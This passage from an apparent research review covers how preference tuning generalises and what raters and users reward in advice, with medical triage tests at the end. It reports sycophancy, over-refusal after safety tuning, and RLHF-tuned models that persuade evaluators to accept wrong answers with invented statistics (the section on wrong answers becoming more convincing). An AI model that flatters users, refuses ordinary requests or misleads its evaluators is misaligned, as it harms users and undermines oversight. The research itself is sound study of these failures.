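A human check gives the judge only limited support, because the judge agreed with volunteers about as often as they agreed with one another, and they often disagreed. The volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers from each forum, with three people rating each set. Excluding ties, they agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of pairs, and with one another on 69% of engineering pairs and 77% of cooking pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.22 to 0.55 between individual volunteers and the judge.

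### From cybercrime to violence

In a third experiment, Karouzos and colleagues tuned the models on preferences for the safer of two answers to harmful requests about cybercrime, then tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. They scored safety as the percentage of answers that OpenAI's automated moderation system did not flag.

Applying KTO directly to pretrained OLMo raised its cybercrime score from 35.94 to 74.52. The gain carried over to violence, where the score rose from 48.22 to 76.49 even though the preference data did not cover that topic.

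A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests can also refuse ordinary requests for advice, where a refusal would often be wrong. Someone asking about a safe dose needs a correct number, and a refusal would pass the moderation check without helping them.

### Adding target data

Preference tuning on one kind of data transferred much better to another when the earlier supervised stage included examples of both. Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, then applied DPO using Reddit preferences. The model scored 68.50 on news, against 58.09 when both stages used only Reddit data. OLMo scored 66.90 with the mixture and 41.70 with Reddit data alone. This approach needs good example answers from the new setting, but no human comparisons of them.

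The order of training also mattered. Llama scored 56.40 on news when supervised fine-tuning on news came before fine-tuning on Reddit, but 35.22 when the order was reversed, even though news was then its most recent training data. The researchers suggest that late training on news made the model lose some of its general ability to summarize. Adding professional material at the end of training may therefore fail, even if the material is good.

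Their other remedy, pseudo-labelling, uses a stronger model to supply the missing preferences. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote up to three summaries of each news article. The researchers treated each of these as the chosen summary and the human-written one from the dataset as the rejected summary, without asking anyone to compare them. They used these pairs for both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

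This produced the highest news scores for both models. But for Llama, supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers alone gave a win rate of 83.37, and none of the five preference methods improved on that. DPO reduced it to 78.50. For OLMo, DPO added less than two points. Most of the benefit came from imitating a larger model on relevant material.

The amount of synthetic data had little effect, and its relevance mattered more. The full set was based on 287,000 articles, but a tenth of it gave almost the same results, 83.68 for supervised fine-tuning alone and 77.08 with DPO.

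The evaluation, however, favours this remedy. In a check of 200 synthetic pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's answer over the human one in 96.5% of the news pairs. The same judge then compared human-written summaries with those of the smaller models, which had learned to write like the larger one. The smaller models' high win rates may partly reflect the judge's bias toward that style, and they do not establish that the summaries were more faithful to the articles.

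The drawback was that the summaries became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between them. A score of zero means that all the summaries have the same meaning. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, Llama scored 0.46. DPO on Reddit preferences reduced this to 0.24, and pseudo-labelling with DPO reduced it to 0.07. Pseudo-labelling with supervised fine-tuning alone also gave 0.07, so the drop to that level did not depend on a preference stage.

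The pseudo-labelled DPO model used the same template to summarise articles about food trends, tourism on Greek islands and the rules of football. Each summary began with what "the article discusses", followed by what its author argues or advises, and then what else the article recommends.

Low variety is sometimes appropriate. Sixteen people who ask the same question about a drug interaction should all receive the same warning, and the paper notes that consistent summaries may contain fewer invented facts. A fixed template is dangerous when people with different needs all receive it. Measuring semantic diversity across repeated answers to one prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

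The researchers recommend pseudo-labelling for constrained, high-stakes tasks where reliability matters most, but warn that in such fields a model may copy the style of the target material without its factual grounding. This risk weakens the recommendation considerably, because their experiments did not measure factual accuracy in a high-stakes field.

### Why DPO can depend on wording

A model tuned with DPO can also act as a reward model. Its implicit score for an answer depends on how much tuning has changed the answer's probability:

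implicit score = (1/λ) log[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)]

A separate, or explicit, reward model instead reads the whole answer and converts the network's internal representation of it into a score. In theory, the two kinds of reward model can express the same preferences. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do so equally well on unfamiliar data.

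Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs, using three language models with two to seven billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer higher. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on new examples from the training source, and in more than 90% on different datasets. The implicit reward model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average, and by 7% at most, across five settings where the test data differed from the training data.

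These differences are modest, but the implicit reward did worse in controlled tests whether the researchers changed the questions or the answers. In one test, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries that the same people had labelled. In another, they kept the questions the same and collected answers from a different model.

The implicit reward model's errors also affected later training. Lin and colleagues had a small DPO-tuned model write new answers, ranked them with either the explicit or the implicit reward model, and tuned the small model again on the ranked answers. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward model and to 11.13% with the implicit one.

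*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof and an experiment against one proposed explanation, that DPO has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The experiment trained models to recognize a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward model, trained with DPO, distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward model, but could not produce a single correct route.

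They trace the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes", "No", "Certainly" or "Never", with starting probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and raters choose "Yes" over "No". In a simplified case where training adjusts only the final word scores, it raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". If each score moves by one unit, the probabilities become about 76%, 10%, 7% and 7%.

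At λ = 1, the implicit scores are then 0.64 for "Yes", −1.36 for "No", and −0.36 for both "Certainly" and "Never". The model has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", but not "Certainly" to "Never", which have the same meanings but were missing from its training data. Training also lowered the score of "Certainly". Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-word answers and fixed internal representations, an implicit reward model always has 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen words.

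An explicit reward model can do better. In the same simplified setting, one training step changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

*h*(new) · [*h*(chosen) − *h*(rejected)]

Here *h* is the internal representation of a question and answer, and the dot product measures how closely two representations align. The score of "Certainly" rises if its representation is closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No", even though the word never appeared in training.

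In a test with longer answers, the researchers wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training had generally made the implicit models prefer disagreement when the answers were reworded.

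In more realistic tests, with six models of up to eight billion parameters, the implicit reward again did worse than the explicit reward when answers were paraphrased or translated, though the explicit reward also lost some accuracy. When the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did as well or better. This qualifies the earlier finding, because explicit reward models have no general advantage when the subject changes.

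A DPO-tuned model that ranks reworded answers poorly may still write good ones. In the news experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO produced summaries that scored about as well as those from PPO and GRPO, which both use an explicit reward. Poor ranking is a greater risk when developers use the model's implicit score to select answers or label new training data.

### Learning preferences from a weaker model

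A developer can use fewer human labels by having a small reward model label data for a larger one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measures how well several such methods transfer to other datasets. The researchers split each preference dataset in half and train a small "teacher" on one half, using human or other reference labels. The teacher then labels the other half, and a larger "student" trains on those labels. The tests use three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and the students have eight billion parameters.

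The main measure is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, on both the source dataset and target datasets of the same broad kind. With standard training, a Qwen student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on the Anthropic Harmless dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. In another case, a student trained with a method that encourages confident predictions was more accurate than its teacher on the source dataset but 0.39 points less accurate on a target dataset.

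That second result scored 1,537.5% on another common measure, which divides the student's gain over the teacher by the gain the student would have made with reference labels. A small gain can produce such a high score if reference labels would have helped very little. For example, if they would have added only 0.1 points, a gain of 1.5 points would score 1,500%.

Some methods improved on the target data but got worse on the source data. In SEAM, the larger model writes reasons for each choice and the smaller one makes the final decision. SEAM beat its teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on two target datasets but was 15.67 points worse on the source dataset. To catch such cases, the researchers subtract any loss on the source from the gain on the target.

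They suspect that training on one dataset pulls the larger model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty during training:

total loss = preference loss + *w* × distance between internal representations

The distance is the average squared difference between the student's internal values for the answer and the frozen copy's, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Anchoring limits changes inside the reward model, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to the model that writes the answers.

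Anchoring raised the student's gain on the Anthropic Helpful dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points when UltraFeedback was the source dataset. Anchoring was the best method or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. These results are consistent with the suspected cause, but a penalty can help for other reasons, such as limiting how closely the student copies its teacher's mistakes.

Anchoring also failed in some cases. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 gained 0.33 points on that dataset and 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but fell 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. All three datasets concern helpful answers, so a shared broad goal did not guarantee transfer. General helpfulness preferences may likewise miss what makes advice helpful to a particular patient or client.

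### Misleading patterns in the tuning data

Reward models and language models can learn any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, even one that doesn't make an answer better. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such features in the datasets for *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and incorrect ones did not. In another, every correct answer to an arithmetic problem was between 1 and 5.

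They planted each of these nine patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tuned Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or KTO. They tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of questions.

In mathematics, the preference methods outperformed supervised fine-tuning at both levels. Their accuracy changed little as the misleading pattern became more common, and sometimes rose. This is good evidence that preference tuning does not always make a model rely on a superficial cue, even when the cue appears in most of the data.

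Supervised fine-tuning did better, however, on questions about a supplied document. With several of the patterns, it scored about 40% to 48%, against 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that learning to reproduce a whole correct answer teaches a model to use the document, while learning by comparing answers gives more weight to whatever distinguishes them. But accuracy also fell more sharply with supervised fine-tuning as the misleading patterns became more common, so its higher scores do not show that it made models better at ignoring those patterns.

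Accuracy fell sharply when nearly all the chosen answers declined to answer the question. If raters of legal advice nearly always preferred a suggestion to consult a lawyer, the tuned model might similarly give that suggestion to a tenant who had asked only for the date on a notice.

Shuieh and colleagues varied how often the planted pattern appeared while keeping the task and method the same, which isolates the pattern's effect. They started from instruction-tuned models, so the experiment does not compare DPO with a model that had no earlier tuning.

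### From these tasks to professional advice

None of these experiments tuned a model on medical, financial or legal preferences and then tested it on a different kind of patient, client or case. Summaries and forum answers let researchers control how the test data differs from the tuning data, but a mistake in them is seldom as serious as a wrong dose or a missed filing deadline. Karouzos and colleagues also tested each change in only one direction. They tested engineering-tuned models on cooking questions, but a model tuned on cooking preferences might not do as well on engineering questions.

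Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the more capable systems that the public uses may have been trained on enough varied material to avoid some of these failures. Shuieh and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model and found signs that misleading patterns affect larger models less, but they call that evidence inconclusive. Size is also not the only uncertainty, since preference tuning affected the cooking answers of Llama and OLMo differently even though the two models were nearly the same size.

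These experiments are also limited by how they measured quality. Those on summaries and forum answers relied mainly on automated judges, and those on reward models counted agreement with preference labels. The volunteers who checked the automated judge on cooking and engineering answers were not required to have expertise in either subject. Their agreement with the judge is useful evidence of what lay readers find helpful, but lay readers may also prefer a clear, confident medical answer even if it gives the wrong dose.

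## Experiments on what raters and users prefer in advice

Most of the training experiments counted an answer as good if a judge preferred it. But people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether the advice is sound, and a model tuned on their choices will learn those preferences too. Several researchers have compared people's preferences with a separate measure of quality, such as a known correct answer, an expert's ranking or success at a task.

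### Agreement with the user

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater picked an answer, with the other features held constant.

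Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether raters preferred it. However, no feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared an answer that agreed with it to a bare correction and to a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got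 harder. The researchers had selected the agreeing answers for their persuasiveness, so these rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary preference data.

The effect on Claude 2 was mixed. Two forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, as the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. But some sycophancy was present before that stage, and best-of-*N* selection with the same reward model reduced two of the three forms tested.

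Agreeing with users is often correct, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account when they repeated the analysis of preference data in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used HH-RLHF and two other datasets: votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. An automated grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, assessed how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid.

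The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
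| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on those cases could still learn to reward agreement in general. Chatbot Arena is more worrying for advice, because its voters favoured agreement more when the stakes were high. But its paired answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways. Unlike the 2023 regression, these figures do not control for other features.

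On this evidence, how much raters favor flattery depends on who they are, what they are asked to judge and which claims the data contain, so it is too broad to say that raters generally reward it. Even a small bias can matter, however, because optimization can amplify it.

Users may also trust a model more when it agrees with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

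Some unwarranted agreement arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 released models messages written to invite agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without the profile, rates ranged from 0.18% to 48%, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. The users and messages were synthetic, so these rates do not estimate how often real users encounter unwarranted agreement.

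### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A rater who wants a correct answer may still reward a wrong one that looks correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning makes raters do this more often. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages, then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to check each answer against the passage.

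These evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after RLHF, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning, they accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. In a similar test with computer programs, where students had ten minutes and could run the code, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

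Before tuning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. The evaluators were no less careful after tuning. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the tuned model's work.

This is strong evidence that preference tuning caused the change, because Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after RLHF. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong, so the problem came mainly from the reward. But the models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have caught more errors.

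### Plans that people prefer and plans that help

Advice can also be correct and still fail to help the person who follows it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 300 maths and trivia questions, for each of which language models wrote two step-by-step plans. The 126 participants first picked the plan they expected to help more. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to solve the question with a calculator or a web search.

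Comparing raw success rates would be misleading if better problem-solvers happened to receive one of the plans more often. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of a task together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. If γ = 1 and θ = 1, a plan that lowers β from 1 to 0 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful. The full model also used the time participants took to reach a correct answer.

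The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan slightly more often (58.7% and 56.3%), and six reward models did so 51% to 60% of the time. On trivia, all six reward models predicted which plan people preferred (60% to 66%) better than which plan helped them (51% to 53%). There was no consistent difference in maths.

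These figures may understate how useful preferences are. Participants tried each plan only about seven times on average, so the label for the more helpful plan must sometimes be wrong, which pulls every judge's score towards 50%. But the random assignment allows a check that does not depend on those labels, and it showed that participants generally did no better with the plan they had picked than with the one they had rejected.

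People tended to prefer shorter plans, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Attractive wording could also mislead them. For a question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, participants preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Several typed the first phrase into the search tool and got an irrelevant page. Everyone who used the "major films" plan succeeded, compared with two-thirds of those who used the other.

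Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by participants and an AI agent. Most failed because the participant or agent carried out a correct step badly. A reviewer who checks only the plan's accuracy would miss this. A patient could likewise measure a medicine wrongly despite having correct instructions. But people can check answers to maths and trivia questions within minutes, whereas the result of pension advice may take decades to appear.

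### Financial, legal and medical advice

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' opinions of an AI adviser with the quality of their decisions. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, discussed four stocks with an adviser based on Llama-3.1 8B, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited that investor.

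The measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. For four stocks without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Swapping two neighbouring stocks lowers a perfect score to 0.8.

Thirty-one participants tried two versions of the adviser, one instructed to be extroverted and the other conscientious. The average correlation was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating their willingness 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one. Their ratings on the other six questions did not differ significantly, except that participants whose preferences both advisers had understood also felt more emotional trust in the extroverted one.

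The difference in willingness is fairly convincing, since it would remain significant after a standard correction for asking seven questions. The difference in guidance is much less certain, because it is smaller than the effect of swapping two neighbouring stocks and Takayanagi and colleagues do not report a significance test for it. The safer conclusion is that clients' enthusiasm did not identify the better adviser.

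A second group of 29 participants compared a personalized adviser, which knew the client's preferences, with one that did not. The correlation between a stock's suitability and how much participants favoured it was 0.31 with the personalized adviser and 0.11 with the other, but participants rated the two advisers almost equally. When the personalized adviser had misunderstood the client, the correlation fell to −0.23, meaning that participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks.

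Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked people in the UK how confident they would feel acting on legal advice about traffic, planning and property law. Each of the 18 questions had one answer from GPT-4o and one from a specialist lawyer. When the source was hidden, 50 participants rated GPT-4o's advice 7.23 out of 9 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller difference, with 7.08 for GPT-4o and 6.82 for the lawyers. Among 50 people who knew the source, the ratings did not differ significantly.

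Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was accurate, so the preference was not necessarily a mistake. But some of the published answers conflict. In one case, a council had told a homeowner to replace a planned metal fence with a timber one. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission and that the rules do not restrict its colour or material, with exceptions for places such as conservation areas. A homeowner who followed GPT-4o's answer might unknowingly give up a right.

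The lawyers were also at a disadvantage because they rarely give advice in one paragraph, and readers may see caution that protects a client as indecision. GPT-4o's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170 for the lawyers', but scored as harder to read. The researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) did take accuracy into account. Participants rated doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers without being able to tell which were which. The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on most measures. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every measure, including validity and trustworthiness, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants may have noticed some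 difference in accuracy, but not enough to rate the low-accuracy answers below the doctors'.

### Confidence and calibration

Confident wording is one plausible reason for these preferences. Takayanagi and colleagues counted words in the two advisers' messages and found that the extroverted adviser used more positive language, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain language. The extroverted adviser also tended to stress a stock's attractions and overlook serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident.

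But the extroverted adviser was also more agreeable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of confidence from that of warmth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research showing that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's decisive tone may have helped it against the lawyers, but they did not test this. Wen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. A cleaner test would give a reward model the same advice in confident and hedged wording and compare the scores.

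Confidence is useful when it matches accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, which included RLHF. The probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often they were right before post-training, but the match was considerably worse afterwards.

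That comparison measured probabilities, which chatbot users rarely see. Someone asking about a rash has to rely on phrases such as "this is almost certainly harmless". Rewarding confident phrases could make them less informative without changing any diagnosis, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50% accuracy. It sounds confident on 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, so about 91% of its confident answers are right. Suppose the reward model then adds 0.5 points for confident wording, whether or not the answer is right. Tuning at λ = 4 multiplies the odds of confident wording by 7.4. The model then sounds confident on about 99 easy questions and 45 hard ones, so about 81% of its confident answers are right. A test that counted correct answers would give the same result before and after tuning.

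The GPT-4 result shows that post-training can damage calibration, but it comes from one 2023 model. It does not establish how closely the confidence of a late-2026 chatbot's wording matches its accuracy.

### Experts, written rubrics and AI feedback

If lay raters reward the wrong things, developers could instead use experts, written criteria or another model as the judge. There is good evidence that a better judge helps. Rewarding actual correctness removed most of the problem Wen and colleagues had found. Sharma and colleagues compared judges on the hardest misconceptions, using each to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. About 75% of the answers chosen with Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

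Giving raters more time does not have the same effect. Wen and colleagues trained another reward model on judgments by people told to do their best without a time limit. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before tuning with this reward model and 65.1% after. Tuning with Chatbot Arena votes produced an increase of about the same size. The raters without a time limit were not necessarily experts, so the result does not rule out a benefit from using specialists.

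The criteria experts use also matter. In the financial study, professionals reviewed text from both versions of the adviser for professionalism and fidelity to the intended personality, but their review did not remove the difference in clients' decisions. The researchers found the weakness only by comparing those decisions with an expert's assessment of what suited each client. Developers who hire doctors or lawyers to choose the better-looking of two answers may therefore benefit little from their expertise. None of these experiments tuned a model on such professionals' preferences, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

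Written rubrics make the grading standard explicit, but they can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric favouring its opposite.

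The researchers then used an AI judge with each rubric to train Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize a value showed unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on its opposite. The rate was higher with emphasis for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. When the judge's instructions included no such value, the rate was 37.9%.

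The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. The rubrics for the opposite values also generally reduced agreement relative to the neutral judge, so written criteria can help as well as harm. A rubric for medical advice could require an answer to identify a dangerous drug interaction even if the patient believes the combination is safe. A rubric that required only a supportive answer could reward a model for not correcting the patient's mistake.

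## Medical tests that change the question or the patient

Outside researchers usually have access only to the released version of a chatbot, but they can change the questions they give it. An altered-question test starts with a case that the model answers correctly. The researcher changes one feature of the case, asks again, and compares the new answer with what a clinician would do. The advice should change if that feature matters medically and stay the same if it doesn't.

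In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026. One case was a 24-year-old man with a slight fever and a three-day sore throat who could still eat and drink. When his message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, ChatGPT Health correctly advised him to monitor his symptoms at home in all 16 trials. Without the test results, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 trials.

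The second answer counts as a mistake only because three physicians judged that home care was right in both versions. Another doctor might reasonably want to see a patient who had not had a strep test. The reliability of an altered-question test therefore depends on the clinical judgement behind it.

A model that fails when a test changes the question or the patient may lack the medical knowledge it needs. It may instead have learned from its pretraining text to link familiar wording to familiar answers, or learned from preference tuning to please the user. The kind of change that causes the failure gives some evidence about which explanation is right.

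### Changing the form of the answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 in which the new option was correct. In one, the original answer was "Reassurance", so a model that could answer the original question only had to select the new option when reassurance was no longer listed.

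In tests in March and April 2025, all six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers, though the article's text and table are inconsistent about which of these three lost the most.

Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of pattern-matching, which is probably the best explanation. The models had usually answered the original questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge is less likely, although a model can recognize a familiar option without understanding why it is right. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason before answering, had the smallest drops. There is little reason to blame preference tuning, because an exam question gives the model no user to agree with. But the new option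 also makes a question harder, since the model has to reject every alternative instead of choosing the best one. The researchers did not test doctors on the altered questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from this difficulty.

Open questions change the test further, because the model has to write the whole answer. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked the free versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions, and published the results in *BMJ Open* in 2026. Experts rated 32% of answers to open questions as highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. Across both types, 19.6% of answers were highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

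Those overall rates do not describe everyday use. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation on subjects where it is common, such as vaccines and stem cells. The difference between open and closed questions is more informative, but longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong. The errors might come from misinformation in the pretraining text or from a tuned habit of going along with leading questions, and this study cannot separate the two.

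The answer format also makes the best-known result on ChatGPT Health harder to interpret. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each. The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it chose seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Recommending less urgent care than the patient needs is called under-triage.

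The 64 answers covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate check of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. The 52% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for emergencies in general.

For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the basic version of all 60 cases on six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote each case in language a patient might use, without adding or removing medical facts. The original instructions required the model to give a letter from A to D, using only the information in the message and asking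 no clarifying questions.

| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The patient's wording did not make the models less accurate when they had to pick a lettered option. When they answered freely, they were scored as under-triaging emergencies much more often, but every one of those errors was a recommendation to get care the same day, which the judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient had to check or report. A real conversation could continue from there, but the test stopped after one answer. Same-day care is still less urgent than going to the emergency department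 immediately, so at least some of these answers may be unsafe.

In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the emergency when they answered freely, so lack of knowledge does not explain their wrong letters. The experiment does not show whether the sensitivity to format came from pretraining or from later tuning.

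### Changing the wording and the remarks around the symptoms

Patients' messages contain many details that should not affect the advice, such as tone or a friend's opinion. *The Medium Is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) examines how such non-clinical information affects models' medical decisions, and *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) covers both human and model decisions.

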